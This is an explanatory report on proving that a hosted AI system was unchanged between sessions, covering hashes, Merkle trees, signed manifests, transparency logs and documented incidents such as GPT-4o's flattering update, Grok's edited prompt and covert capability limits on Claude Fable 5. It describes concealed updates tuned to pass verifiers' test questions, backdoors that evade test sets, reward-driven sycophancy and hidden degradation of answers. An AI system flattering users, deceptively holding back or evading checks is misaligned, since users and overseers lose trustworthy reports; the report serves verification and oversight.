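# Proving that an AI system was not altered between sessions: verification methods and what they show about its values and reasoning

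## What can change between two sessions, and what it means to be the same

Verifying the integrity of a deployed AI system means gathering evidence, which someone other than its operator can check, that the system answering today is the same one that answered on an earlier date. The evidence may be a signed record, a statement from the hardware, a repeated calculation, a mathematical proof or a comparison of behaviour. It is needed because people mostly use language models, the programs behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, as a service on someone else's machines, where they see only a name and some text. In *Silent Updates*, Abraham and Bucknall (2026) examined nine companies that sell access to their own models. None published enough information for an outsider to confirm that the model on sale was the one described in the company's safety documents.

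An imaginary hospital rents a triage assistant, a language model that reads a nurse's notes on each emergency patient and proposes one of five levels of urgency. The hospital's safety board tested the assistant and approved it on 1 March. On 1 June, the assistant rates a man with chest pain as able to wait. The senior nurse remembers similar patients being seen immediately in the spring, and she asks whether this is still the system the board approved.

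### The parts of a configuration

Training sets a model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine how it turns input into output. In ordinary use, the server reads the weights to compute an answer but does not change them, so a new session (one continuous exchange with the system) starts from the same weights as the last unless somebody has replaced them. The model can continue a conversation because the earlier text is sent to it again. According to Anthropic's *Using the Messages API*, the interface is stateless, meaning the developer's software sends the whole conversation with every request, and the earlier turns under the model's name need not have come from the model. A beta feature lets Anthropic's servers hold the conversation instead, but a thread expires five minutes after its last request. If the triage assistant greets a nurse by name in a new session in June, some program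 has stored her name and put it back into the input.

There are experimental exceptions. *In-Cell Learning* (2026) describes language models that update their own weights during use by adding a correction to an unchanged base. A check of the base then passes even though the effective weights have changed. The paper does not claim that the corrected model keeps any property certified for the base, and its measurements suggest that such properties are not preserved. In the worst case measured, perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, rose from 28.67 to 71.0 on material from another domain.

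The weights are only one part of the system that answers the nurse. *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (Ristea and Mavroudis, 2026) counts as configuration any component that may materially affect the behaviour under evaluation. The triage assistant has ten such components. The first is the weights, which a provider can replace without changing the model's name. Anthropic promises in *Model IDs and versioning* that new weights always come with a new identifier, whereas OpenAI announced in February 2026 that it was updating GPT-5.2 Instant, which kept its name.

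An adapter, a small set of extra weights, can change the model's behaviour while the main file stays untouched. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) gave a small model one step of further training, once in the ordinary way and once through an adapter. The adapter moved the model about three thousand times less than ordinary training did, which helps to explain why adapters were the hardest change for their test to detect. A provider can also change the number format, the precision at which it stores and computes the model's numbers. Lowering the precision, known as quantization, saves memory and money but rounds the numbers. In the two common 16-bit formats, for example, 1.00012 becomes exactly 1 (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025, *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*).

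Serving software groups requests from many customers into batches, spreads the arithmetic over the hardware and wraps each message in a template. Hosts that run the same public model can differ noticeably in how they do this. *DiFR* (2025) cites an evaluation in which some companies serving the model Kimi K2 reached only 61 to 72 per cent similarity to a reference installation on coarse statistics of the model's tool calls. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) describes such gaps as consistent with differences in templates, number formats and serving software. Sampling settings control how the system picks each next token (a word or part of a word) from the candidates scored by the model. The best-known setting, temperature, controls how often the system picks an unlikely candidate.

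The model works with other components that a nurse never sees. The system prompt holds the operator's instructions, and adding one line about avoiding needless emergency ratings could lead the system to send the man with chest pain to the waiting room. Tools let the system search a drug database or the hospital's guidelines, so its advice can change when either one is updated. Filters, often smaller models, block or replace certain inputs and outputs. Anthropic warns that its request router, safety classifiers and sampling logic can change while the weights stay fixed. It says that when a model behaves unexpectedly under an unchanged identifier, the most likely cause is an infrastructure update.

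Routing determines which model answers a request. OpenAI's *GPT-5 system card*, from August 2025, described a router that chose between a fast model and a slower one for each request, and that OpenAI continuously retrained on signals such as users switching models. The following month, the software developer Willison (2025) quoted Nick Turley, head of ChatGPT, as saying that the service had begun testing switches to a different model for single messages on sensitive or emotional topics. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT*, the service still switched models automatically for safety in October 2026, and subscribers on the most expensive plan who used up their weekly allowance of GPT-6 Pro continued on a GPT-5.6 model. The last of the ten parts is saved memory, which consists of notes and past conversations that software loads into a new session. Two nurses can put the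 same question to the same weights on the same day and get different answers because their stored notes differ.

Customers can see little of this. As *Ventor-QTest* (2026) points out, they normally observe only the text of the response and some metadata that the provider controls. The metadata may be inconclusive. Over two months in 2026, Ristea and Mavroudis sent an identical request 11,600 times to one dated OpenAI model name and received 37 different backend identifiers. This shows that a dated name does not guarantee a single serving configuration, but not that the weights changed, because OpenAI does not publish exactly what the identifier covers.

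### Five kinds of sameness

When the nurse asks for "the same system", she could mean any of five things.

- Same files: every stored item in the configuration, from the weights to the system prompt and the saved notes, is identical bit for bit.
- Same computation: for any input, the hardware carries out the same arithmetic in the same order and arrives at the same intermediate numbers.
- Same distribution of outputs: for any input, each possible answer is as likely as it was before.
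- Same values: across many situations, the system prefers, refuses and prioritises as it did before.
- Same reasoning on a given case: the computation that leads from this patient's notes to this rating relies on the same findings and combines them in the same way. The explanation that the system prints is a separate matter.

Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *From Models to Services*, turn sameness of distribution into something that a contract could contain. Let *S*(*x*) be the distribution of complete outputs that the service gives for a request *x*, and *M*\*(*x*) the distribution that the agreed model would give. On a set of requests *X*, the service delivers the agreed model if

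*D*(*S*(*x*), *M*\*(*x*)) ≤ ε for every *x* in *X*,

where *D* is an agreed measure of the distance between two distributions and ε is an allowance for harmless numerical noise. Complete outputs include any hidden reasoning text that the customer pays for and never receives. Chauvin and colleagues use a stricter definition, under which two services are equivalent only if their distributions are equal for all prompts.

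Same computation is the most demanding of these standards apart from file identity, and most of the others follow from it. If the arithmetic agrees on every input and the system draws its random numbers in the same way, every answer is as likely as before. The reasoning in the chest-pain case is also the same, since it is part of the computation. Same distribution implies same values on two conditions. First, the distributions must match on every input, including long conversations and requests to tools, because a system can match on a list of test questions and still have a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when a particular trigger is present. Second, "values" must mean dispositions that show in conduct. Someone who takes values to be an inner state behind the conduct will not accept the inference.

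Identical files guarantee identical computation only if the hardware, the random seed and the grouping of requests are also the same. Computers round after each step, so the order of addition can change the result. In the 16-bit format BF16, adding 0.0016 to 0.0027 and then adding 1 gives roughly 1.008, but adding the two small numbers to 1 one at a time gives 1. A server adds numbers in a different order when it handles a different number of requests together, so the last digits of the numbers used to compute the rating on 1 June may depend on how many other people were using the service at that moment.

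Yuan and colleagues measured how much such differences can affect a model's output. They ran four models on twelve combinations of graphics processor type, processor count and batch size, with the software always taking the most probable token, which should remove chance. One model trained to reason at length varied in accuracy by a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points on a set of competition mathematics problems, and its answers differed in length by up to 9,000 tokens. The outputs diverged where two tokens were almost equally probable. In one example, "have" beat "know" by 46.65 to 46.64 per cent in one run and lost to it in another, and the two texts differed from then on. This is a worst case, since the same model varied by only about 1 point on a second mathematics benchmark, and 32-bit arithmetic removed nearly all of the variation. Still, it shows that identical weights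 and prompts can produce different computation, output and written reasoning. There is no evident reason why rounding would make a triage assistant assign lower urgency in general, so identical files remain good evidence of identical values, though conduct can still vary with the system's input.

The inferences in the opposite direction all fail.

| What someone has shown | What does not follow | Counterexample |
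|---|---|---|
| Same computation | Same files | An engineer saves identical weights in another file format. Every byte-level check fails and no arithmetic changes. |
| Same distribution | Same files or same computation | An engineer renumbers the units inside one layer and rearranges the connecting weights to match. The model computes the same function, apart from rounding, from a different file. |
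| Same distribution | Same reasoning | One calculator multiplies digit by digit and another looks the product up in a table. They agree on every sum. |
| Same values | Same files, computation or distribution | An update alters only the tone of the answers. |
| Same values | Same reasoning | Two versions both put patient safety first, and one of them misreads a blood pressure. |
| Same reasoning on one case | Any of the other four | A backdoored model handles the chest-pain notes exactly as before, because they do not contain the trigger. |

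### Hashes, signatures and commitments

Of the kinds of sameness, only identity of files can be shown easily and with near certainty, using three tools from cryptography. A hash function turns a file of any size into a short string, commonly 64 characters long. Changing a single weight produces a completely different string, and nobody knows a practical way to construct another file with the same string. The method works on large models; *In-Cell Learning* applies a check of this kind to more than 24 billion weights. If the board wrote down the hash of the approved file on 1 March, anyone who has the file on 1 June can confirm that it is unchanged. The match does not show that the server used that file for the man with chest pain.

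Ristea and Mavroudis draw a useful comparison with Git, the system programmers use to track the history of their code. Git identifies each saved state by a hash of its contents, so an identifier always refers to the same state. Programmers can also attach a readable tag such as "release 2", but a tag keeps pointing to the same state only because people agree not to move it. The public names of hosted models work like tags.

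A digital signature ties a statement to whoever issued it. The provider keeps a private key, which is required to produce a valid signature, and publishes a matching public key that anyone can use to check the signature. The hospital can then confirm that the provider issued a record reading "this hash was in service on 1 March" and that nobody has edited the record since. The signature doesn't show that the record is true, because a provider can sign a false one just as easily.

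A commitment lets a provider keep its weights or system prompt secret while binding itself to them in advance. The provider will not hand its weights to a hospital, but it can publish a hash, a value computed from the weights that no other weights would match. A system prompt is short enough that an outsider could hash guesses until one matched, so the provider adds a secret random number before hashing. It can later show an auditor the prompt and the number, and the auditor can recompute the published value.

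### Who has to be convinced, and of whose innocence

The prover is the party that claims nothing has changed, in this case the provider, and the verifier is the party that checks the claim. There may be several verifiers, with different levels of access. The nurse, as user, sees only the answer on her screen. The hospital, as business customer, has a contract and perhaps some logs. The imaginary hospital rents a shared service, so it cannot compute hashes itself. A hospital with a private deployment, in which the model runs in an environment that the customer controls or audits, could do so, and Zhou and colleagues note that such deployments are common in health care. An auditor who tested a version before its release wants to know whether the public received that version. A regulator, as Chauvin and colleagues observe, makes an initial assessment and then assumes that the provider keeps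 serving the same model.

Developers may also want proof of which model version is running. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026) reports that participants at a workshop on AI verification saw a commercial motive for such proof, since a developer would like to detect tampering by its own staff. Anthropic has publicly committed to a prototype that would sign outputs so that others can attribute them to a specific set of weights.

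A system may have been altered by an outsider who planted something in a downloaded component or stole a password, by an insider with legitimate access (xAI blamed rogue employees for two altered system prompts in 2025), or by the provider, which saves money by serving a smaller or more heavily quantized model. An update may also have gone wrong. How much a piece of evidence is worth depends on the cause. Ristea and Mavroudis separate routine maintenance, which changes the configuration behind a name without any deceit, from a concealed update, in which the provider tunes the new configuration to reproduce the old answers to the questions it expects a verifier to ask. A modest set of test questions has a fair chance of exposing a careless change but very little chance of exposing a concealed one. *Ventor-QTest* also distinguishes persistent deviations from intermittent ones. A provider that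 switches to a lighter model only at busy hours will pass a test run when demand is low.

### What the hospital wants proved

Put exactly, the nurse's question contains three claims.

1. The configuration that produced the disputed rating on 1 June matched the configuration of 1 March in all ten parts, or the provider can list every difference. The evidence has to concern that particular request, since a server that passes inspection on 2 June may have run something else the day before. If the assistant keeps notes between sessions, its saved memory will have grown since March, and the board must decide whether it approved an assistant with memory or without.
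2. Across the range of patients in the approval tests, the assistant assigns urgency, defers to a doctor and declines to answer as it did on 1 March, within a tolerance that the board fixed beforehand.
3. Given this man's notes, the March system would have relied on the same findings, combined them in the same way and arrived at the same rating.

The first claim concerns files and the record of their use, the second concerns distribution and values, and the third concerns reasoning on one case. None of them concerns whether the board was right in March. Ristea and Mavroudis split any statement that a system is safe into two assertions: that some configuration was evaluated and found safe, and that later users are dealing with that configuration. Proof that the system is unchanged supports only the second assertion. If the board's tests included no patient with chest pain, the assistant may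 have underrated such patients from the start, and the hospital could establish all three claims while the fault remained.

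## Recorded cases of deployed systems that changed

Operators have admitted several times that a system changed while its name stayed the same, and their accounts show which part of the configuration was responsible. Outsiders had measured such changes earlier. In 2023, Chen, Zaharia and Zou gave the same questions to the March and June versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the models then behind ChatGPT, and found that performance on some tasks had changed sharply. They could not determine what OpenAI had altered.

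### New versions under an old name

An April 2025 update to GPT-4o changed the values the model showed in its behaviour. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company had issued five major updates to GPT-4o in ChatGPT since May 2024. Each involved new post-training, the stage that turns a general text predictor into an assistant. In part of this stage, the model writes answers, reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. For the April update, OpenAI added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Users sometimes favour agreement, and OpenAI believes that this signal and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. The new model endorsed users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Infobae's *ChatGPT gratis responde más corto y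 adula menos, pero cometió más errores* (2026) cites a user's report that ChatGPT had supported a decision to stop taking a medicine.

OpenAI began rolling out the new version of GPT-4o on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. Late on Sunday it edited the system prompt to reduce the harm, and on Monday it began restoring the earlier version, which took about 24 hours. In less than a week, OpenAI had served the old model, the new model, and the new model with a corrective prompt, all under the name GPT-4o. Because OpenAI made both switches gradually, two people who asked the same question at the same moment may have gotten answers from different models.

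OpenAI's tests before release had looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update liked it. Some expert testers felt the behaviour was slightly off, but no test in the release process measured sycophancy, and the company released the update. It did not announce the change because it expected the difference to be subtle. A customer with a hash of the weights could have learned on 25 April that the model was different. But every earlier update would have changed the hash too, so a mismatch would not have distinguished the harmful update from the others.

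OpenAI was more open about a similar change on 29 October 2026, when it updated GPT-6 Luna, the model behind the free version of ChatGPT, to make its answers shorter and less flattering. As Infobae reports, it also published a comparison with the 7 October version, and the new version made more factual errors on all six measures. OpenAI showed the error rates only in a chart, but it gave figures for its health tests. The average answer became about 12 per cent shorter. On HealthBench, a set of medical questions, the length-adjusted score fell from 50.4 to 48.2 out of 100, and on the harder questions from 27.2 to 22.8. A mental health test fell from 51.73 to 48.68, a drop of about three times the standard error that OpenAI gives for the new version's score. The model still made fewer factual errors than its August predecessor, and these losses are modest, but they matter more to a hospital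 than the tone OpenAI set out to change.

### Changes outside the weights

Somebody edited the system prompt of xAI's chatbot Grok, in the version that replies to posts on X, at about 3.15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May 2025. The edit led Grok to begin raising claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa. In a statement quoted by VentureBeat, xAI said that the edit was unauthorised and directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. Whoever made it had bypassed xAI's review process, according to Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*. The Decoder (2025) notes that xAI had given the same explanation for an incident in February.

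xAI responded by publishing its system prompts on GitHub, a public site for sharing code, and promised stricter review and a team to watch Grok's answers around the clock. Readers can now follow every edit to the published text, though, as with a hash, that does not show what the server used for a particular reply.

A system prompt can also hold a safety measure that the weights lack. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 reports that the new model handled some conversations about suicide and self-harm worse than earlier models did. Anthropic largely corrected this by updating the system prompt of its own website, claude.ai. A hospital that used the same weights through the developer interface would write its own system prompt, so it would have to add the correction itself.

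Serving software can degrade a model by accident. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three faults that overlapped in August and September 2025. From 5 August, some requests to Claude Sonnet 4 went to servers configured for an upcoming version of the service that could take in a million tokens at once. This affected 0.8 per cent of requests at first, but a routine load-balancing change raised the share to 16 per cent in the worst hour of 31 August. A user who had reached a wrong server was likely to return to it with the next message. About 30 per cent of users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had at least one message misrouted. On Amazon's platform, which sells access to the same model, the share of misrouted requests never exceeded 0.18 per cent.

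On 25 August a misconfiguration began to give high probability to tokens that rarely fit, and a few people who asked questions in English got answers containing Thai or Chinese characters. In the same week Anthropic rewrote the code that picks each token. The rewrite removed a workaround from December 2024 that had hidden an error in the fast approximate method the servers used to find the most probable tokens. With certain batch sizes and model configurations, this method sometimes returned completely wrong results. The same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next, and switching on debugging tools could change the outcome. The code gave correct results on ordinary processors, so someone who re-ran logged requests on other equipment could have found the discrepancy.

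Users began to complain in early August, but Anthropic did not open an investigation until late in the month. Its own evaluations had missed the problems, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. Privacy controls also limited which conversations engineers could read. The company has since promised to run quality tests continuously on its live systems. It attributes all three faults to infrastructure alone, so a hash of the weights would presumably have matched throughout.

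### Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public on 9 June 2026. According to the system card, it has the same weights as Mythos 5, which Anthropic reserves for vetted partners, but different safeguards. The safeguards alone can alter a measured result. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, a benchmark of programming tasks, Mythos 5 averaged 88.0 per cent and Fable 5 averaged 84.3. In 20.9 per cent of Fable's trials, a safeguard stopped the model and passed the rest of the task to the less capable Claude Opus 4.8.

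Most of these safeguards were visible to the user. When a classifier, a program that sorts requests by topic, flagged a question about cyberattacks or biology, Opus 4.8 answered instead and a notice explained the switch. But in the original card, quoted by Willison (2026), Anthropic announced that it would limit Fable's effectiveness on requests aimed at frontier model development, such as building the software for training large models or designing AI chips. Anthropic wrote that these safeguards would "not be visible to the user" and that no other model would take over.

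According to the card, Anthropic could modify the prompt, apply parameter-efficient fine-tuning (which usually means an adapter), or use a steering vector, a set of numbers added to the model's internal activity to push its output in a chosen direction. The estimate was that the measure would affect about 0.03 per cent of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1 per cent of organisations. The stated reason for it was to avoid speeding up competitors who might lack adequate safeguards.

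None of these methods needs to alter the main weights, so a hash of those weights would have matched. Random testing would hardly have been more useful. With 0.03 per cent of requests affected, a tester would need about 10,000 random requests from ordinary traffic for a 95 per cent chance of including even one affected request, and would then have to recognise the weakened answer. Comparing answers from one day to the next would not have helped either, because the safeguard had been active since the release and depended on the topic of the request.

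Critics learned of the covert limits by reading the card. Goldman (2026) reports in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* that the protests began within hours and centred on one paragraph of the 319-page document. Nathan Lambert, who works on openly published models, objected that Anthropic was underhandedly withdrawing access to a tool he needed. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, called the policy "secret sabotage". Jeremy Howard, who heads the research group Fast AI, complained that Anthropic would keep using its best model for the same research it was obstructing elsewhere.

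Anthropic backed down the next day and told Fortune (2026) that flagged requests would "visibly fall back to Opus 4.8" from that week. In a fuller explanation, reproduced in a second post by Willison (2026), it said that a visible safeguard takes longer to make robust because people can probe it for weaknesses. It said that an invisible one can be aimed more narrowly and wrongly flags very few requests, which had allowed it to release the model sooner. The company called this "the wrong tradeoff" and apologised.

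The card now matches that promise. Anthropic revised it on 11 June and recorded the revision in a changelog, though the original description is gone. Anthropic's own apps send a flagged request to the latest Opus model and show the user which model answered. In the main developer interface, the server blocks the request by default and returns a reason, but developers can choose automatic fallback instead. In a section on the model's welfare, Anthropic confirms that the first version involved "runtime modification of Claude's capabilities". It also reports that early prototypes caused repeated reasoning failures, which it treated as apparent distress, and that it found no increase in such distress with the version it launched.

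Fable 5 changed again within weeks. On 12 June the American government restricted foreign access to the model on national security grounds, and Anthropic switched it off for everyone. According to The Batch's *Restoration of Claude Fable 5, Gemini's Video Dev Engine*, it returned on 1 July with added guardrails that sent more cybersecurity questions to Opus 4.8. Some users soon complained that it had become worse, and Anthropic acknowledged that some routine programming tasks would also fall back to Opus 4.8. A customer who tested Fable 5 on 10 June could therefore send it the same task in July and get an answer from Opus 4.8.

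### Specifications for the whole system

Several developers publish a document, often called a model spec, that sets out how their models should behave. Anthropic's is called Claude's Constitution. It asks Claude either to help as well as it can or to make clear where it is falling short, and it rules out deceptively holding back. Forethought's *Notes on Inference Integrity* argues that the hidden safeguard plausibly broke this commitment even though the model was still trained to keep it. The model had learned to be open about its limits, but the software around it degraded its answers anyway.

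Forethought concludes from this that an operator could use the same technique to make an honest model less honest on a sensitive question, or an impartial one favour a government, and could restrict the effect to a single political party or person. It argues that such a change would be much easier to hide than a change to the aims of training, and that the operator could introduce and withdraw it quickly. Once a company has built the tools for this, governments may press it to use them, as they have pressed social media companies to promote or hide certain kinds of speech.

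Forethought proposes that companies either apply their model specs with equal weight to every deployment or write a "system spec" that describes how the whole system operates. It also proposes that they promise not to use undisclosed interventions that alter answers under certain conditions, so that an employee who discovered one would have clear grounds for reporting it. Anthropic had disclosed its safeguard, but deep inside a long document, so Forethought also asks for a standard for how prominent disclosures must be.

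Anthropic's argument about probing is a reason to keep the details of a safeguard secret, but a company can do that and still tell users when the safeguard has intervened. Enforcement is harder. With a system spec, the hospital would know what the provider had promised about prompts, filters and routing, but it would still need evidence that the provider had kept the promise on 1 June. Forethought itself describes the protection from pledges as rather weak until third parties can verify them.

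### What the record leaves out

| Date | What changed | Did the main weights change? | Who noticed | Check that could have shown it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | GPT-4o flattered users after new training | Yes | Users and OpenAI's own monitoring | Hash of the weights to show a change, test for flattery to show its direction |
| May 2025 | Somebody edited Grok's system prompt | xAI reported only a prompt change | People reading its replies on X | Trustworthy record of the prompt used for each reply |
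| August–September 2025 | Claude requests went to the wrong servers | Anthropic reported only a routing fault | Users | Record of which server handled each request |
| August–September 2025 | Two faults affected how Claude picked tokens | No, by Anthropic's account | Users | Re-running logged requests on other equipment |
| June 2026 | Fable 5 gave weakened answers on one topic | The named methods did not require it | Readers of the system card | Record of every component applied to a request, or test questions on that topic |
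| July 2026 | Fable 5 passed more requests to Opus 4.8 | Not reported | Anthropic announced new guardrails and users complained | Record of which model answered |
| October 2026 | GPT-6 Luna became briefer and less accurate | Not stated, but OpenAI issued a new version | OpenAI announced it | The same test questions put to both versions |

Every case in the table became known because the operator announced the change or the symptoms were hard to miss. A user can post a screenshot of Thai characters in an English answer, but if an update made the triage assistant slightly more willing to let patients with chest pain wait, no single nurse would see anything to report. The table therefore cannot be used to estimate how often deployed systems change or what share of the changes is deliberate. Checks that would have caught all seven cases might still miss most unreported changes.

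Anthropic appears in more rows of the table than any other company, partly because it published a detailed postmortem and a changelog. This doesn't show that its systems change more often than those of a company that publishes neither. Operators also reported most of the causes in the table themselves. Anthropic states in the postmortem that it never lowers quality because of demand, time of day or server load. The faults it describes are consistent with that claim, but the postmortem contains no serving logs that customers could use to check it.

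## Pinned versions, file hashes and signed records

### What a version name promises

A customer who wants to avoid unannounced changes can request a pinned version, a model name that the provider promises to keep attached to one snapshot of the model. Many of these names include a date, but customers can't reliably tell whether a name is pinned by checking for one. Anthropic dropped dates from its names with the Claude 4.6 generation, so claude-sonnet-4-6 is a fixed snapshot, while claude-sonnet-4-5 was an alias for the most recent dated snapshot of that version. Google offers "stable" names whose models "usually don't change", and "latest" names that it moves to each new release after two weeks' notice. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the documentation page for that model, says snapshots keep performance and behaviour consistent, but it lists only the undated name gpt-6-astra.

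Anthropic promises not to update the "weights or configuration" behind an existing model name, but it uses "configuration" narrowly, leaving out the software around the model. Its 2025 documentation went further, stating that models with the same date were identical on every platform. Yet the routing fault of August 2025 affected far more Claude Sonnet 4 requests on Anthropic's own platform than on Amazon's, so customers using the same dated model were not getting the same service.

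OpenAI also makes changes without renaming its models. OpenAI's *Changelog* records that on 25 September 2026, three days after releasing GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, the company corrected a fault in how both models encoded images. It kept the same names and advised customers who use images to repeat their evaluations. In November it released health care versions of its models, which combine a model with software for clinical questions and an index of medical sources for web searches. A hospital that rents one would need to know whether the provider has pinned the software and the index as well as the model.

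Customers have also lost control of some settings. GPT-6 Astra does not accept a custom temperature, and Anthropic's *Model deprecations* shows that the company removed temperature and two related settings from the version of its developer interface dated 21 October 2026. A hospital that approved its assistant at a temperature of 0 can no longer request that setting in that version.

A pinned version lasts only until the provider retires it. Anthropic gives at least 60 days' notice before retiring public models, and it gave exactly 60 days for Claude Opus 4.5, from 23 November 2026 to 22 January 2027. OpenAI promises at least six months' notice for generally available models, at least three months for specialised variants and as little as two weeks for previews, unless safety or compliance requires faster retirement. It gave three months' notice for the dated snapshots of GPT-4o and GPT-4.1.

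Requests to a retired Claude model fail with an error, and Google Cloud typically returns an error for retired models too. For continuity, an error is better than an unannounced substitute, but the customer can no longer compare the old model with its replacement. If the provider had retired the March model by the time the nurse asked her question, the hospital could not have given it the man's notes. Anthropic has committed to keeping the weights of retired models, and OpenAI may sell dedicated capacity for a model after its shutdown date. A hospital could negotiate access to a retired model in advance.

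OpenAI has offered two fields that help customers notice changes to the system behind a model name. The customer can send a seed, a number that fixes the random choices in sampling, and the reply can include a system fingerprint, a string that represents the configuration of the servers. OpenAI's *Create chat completion* promises only a "best effort" at repeatable output and advises customers to watch the fingerprint for changes. OpenAI wrote in 2023 that outputs will only "mostly be identical" even when the seed, settings and fingerprint all match. Microsoft, which sells access to the same models, warns that longer answers are generally less repeatable.

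Customers cannot recompute the fingerprint as they would a hash, so Ristea and Mavroudis could not trace the changes they saw in it to a particular cause. OpenAI may also be phasing out the seed. Developers in the forum thread *Is the seed parameter getting deprecated?* complain that the company's newer interface, which it recommends for new projects, does not accept one.

For more than four months in 2025, Chauvin and colleagues sent hourly requests to 189 endpoints, each a particular model as sold by a particular company, to check whether the models changed. Shifts in token probabilities suggested 37 changes, none of them at OpenAI's 19 endpoints, but no company confirmed any. When the researchers asked about earlier suspected changes, xAI and Fireworks did not reply, and Lambda and Nebius declined to give details, though Nebius said it makes changes regularly. Of the 37 suspected changes,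 34 affected models with public weights. Anyone can download and hash those weights, but this did not make the hosted service stable.

### Recording a whole configuration

To offer more than a name, a provider can record the configuration file by file, starting with a hash of every weight file. It then combines the hashes in a Merkle tree by joining them in pairs, hashing each pair, and repeating with the results until a single hash, the root, remains.

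This example uses a toy hash that squares a number, divides the result by 997 and keeps the remainder. Suppose the triage assistant consists of four files containing the numbers 1205, 3377, 5120 and 8643. The third file hashes to 279 and the fourth to 227. Writing these two values side by side as 279227 and applying the same rule gives 501, the hash of the pair. Between March and June, somebody flips the last bit of the third file, turning 5120 into 5121.

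| Value | 1 March | 1 June |
|---|---|---|
| Hash of file 1 | 393 | 393 |
| Hash of file 2 | 443 | 443 |
| Hash of file 3 | 279 | 550 |
| Hash of file 4 | 227 | 227 |
| Hash of files 1 and 2 together | 798 | 798 |
| Hash of files 3 and 4 together | 501 | 728 |
| Root | 243 | 212 |

The altered bit changes only the values that depend on file 3, including the root. The hospital can therefore keep just the root and still detect a change in any file. If it also keeps the intermediate values, it can find the altered file by following the mismatches down the tree.

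An auditor can also use the tree to check one file without seeing the others. The provider gives the auditor file 3 and the values 227 and 798. The auditor hashes the file to get 279, combines 279 with 227 to get 501, and combines 798 with 501 to get 243, the root recorded in March. For a million files, twenty values would be enough. The toy hash offers no security, since a file containing the number 862 also hashes to 279. Real systems use functions such as SHA-256, which has 2²⁵⁶ possible outputs.

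The root covers only the files in the tree, so the provider also writes a manifest that lists every part of the configuration. The triage assistant's manifest might look like this:

| Part of the configuration | Entry in the manifest |
|---|---|
| Weights and adapters | Merkle root of all the files, or the words "no adapter" |
| Number format and serving software | Precision, software versions, processor type and hash of the message template |
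| Sampling settings | Temperature and other settings, with the version of the sampling code |
| System prompt | Hash of the exact text together with a secret random number |
| Tools | Version of each tool and hashes of the drug database and guidelines |
| Filters and routing | Hash of each filter model, its thresholds and the rule that selects a model |
| Saved memory | Hash of the stored notes at the start of the session |

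Some of these entries change often. If the drug database receives daily updates, the hospital must either freeze a copy or accept a new manifest every day. Even an extra space in a system prompt changes its hash as completely as a new instruction does.

A hospital that writes its own system prompt can record it without the provider's help. OpenAI has set 30 November 2026 as the shutdown date for a feature that stores reusable prompts on its servers, and it tells customers to move the text into their own software. The hospital can hash the prompt there and keep every earlier version.

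Finally, the provider signs and dates the manifest. To support the date, the provider can send the manifest's hash to an independent time-stamping service, which signs the hash along with the current time. This prevents the provider from writing a manifest in June and passing it off as one from March.

### Signing tools for models

*Launch of Model Signing v1.0* (Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues, 2025) announces free software that signs and verifies models of any size and file format. Engineers from Google, NVIDIA and the security company HiddenLayer lead the project, which is part of the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF). The software writes a manifest that lists the path and hash of each file (Red Hat, *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore*).

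A single signature covers the whole manifest. According to OpenSSF, the manifest can include weights, configuration files, datasets and tokenizers (files that define how a model splits text into tokens). The format also has a section for custom entries, but OpenSSF says this section is not yet supported. Until it is, a provider could save its system prompt and sampling settings as ordinary files and sign them along with the weights.

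Signers can use their own long-term keys or Sigstore, a public signing service. With Sigstore, a signer logs in through an existing account, and the service issues a certificate that links a temporary key to that account and expires within minutes. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* gives sample commands for verifying a model, in which the user specifies the expected signer and the login service that confirmed the signer's identity.

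OpenSSF considers signing important because the team that trains a model is generally not the team that deploys it. If a hospital downloads a public model and runs it on its own computers, its software can recompute the hashes each time it loads the model and stop if one has changed. With a hosted service, the hospital can check only the signature on the manifest.

### Public logs and published prompts

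A dishonest provider could sign two different manifests for 1 March and show one to the hospital and the other to the regulator. Both signatures would be valid. A public append-only log makes this deception much riskier. Its operator can add entries but cannot remove them unnoticed. Web browsers already rely on such logs, through a scheme called Certificate Transparency, to detect false website certificates, and Sigstore keeps one for software signatures.

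The log's operator, which may be the provider or another organisation, places each manifest in a Merkle tree and regularly publishes a signed statement of the root and the number of entries. It must prove to anyone who asks that the tree contains a given manifest, in the same way that the auditor checked file 3. It must also prove on request that the current tree still contains all the entries covered by any earlier root, in their original order, with additions only at the end.

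Suppose the four numbers in the worked example are entries in a log. The operator shows the hospital 5120 as the third entry and shows the regulator 5121. Each receives a valid proof, but the hospital holds a signed statement that the root of the four-entry log is 243, and the regulator holds one giving it as 212. Anyone who compares the two statements can see that the operator signed contradictory records. Even as the two versions grow, the operator can never prove that one extends the other, so it has to permanently prevent the hospital and the regulator from comparing their statements.

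The hospital and the regulator may never compare roots, so some logs use witnesses, independent organisations that sign a new root only after checking that it extends the last one they signed. The hospital's software might accept a root only if three of five named witnesses have signed it. Any two groups of three share at least one member, so the operator could not maintain two versions of the log without a dishonest or compromised witness. Witnesses check only that everyone sees the same manifest, not whether it is accurate.

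Published system prompts are a simpler public record. Anthropic publishes dated versions of the prompts for its own apps. xAI keeps Grok's prompts on GitHub, where Git links each saved state to the previous one by its hash. xAI can still replace this history, and a new visitor would not notice, but anyone who had kept a copy of the old one would.

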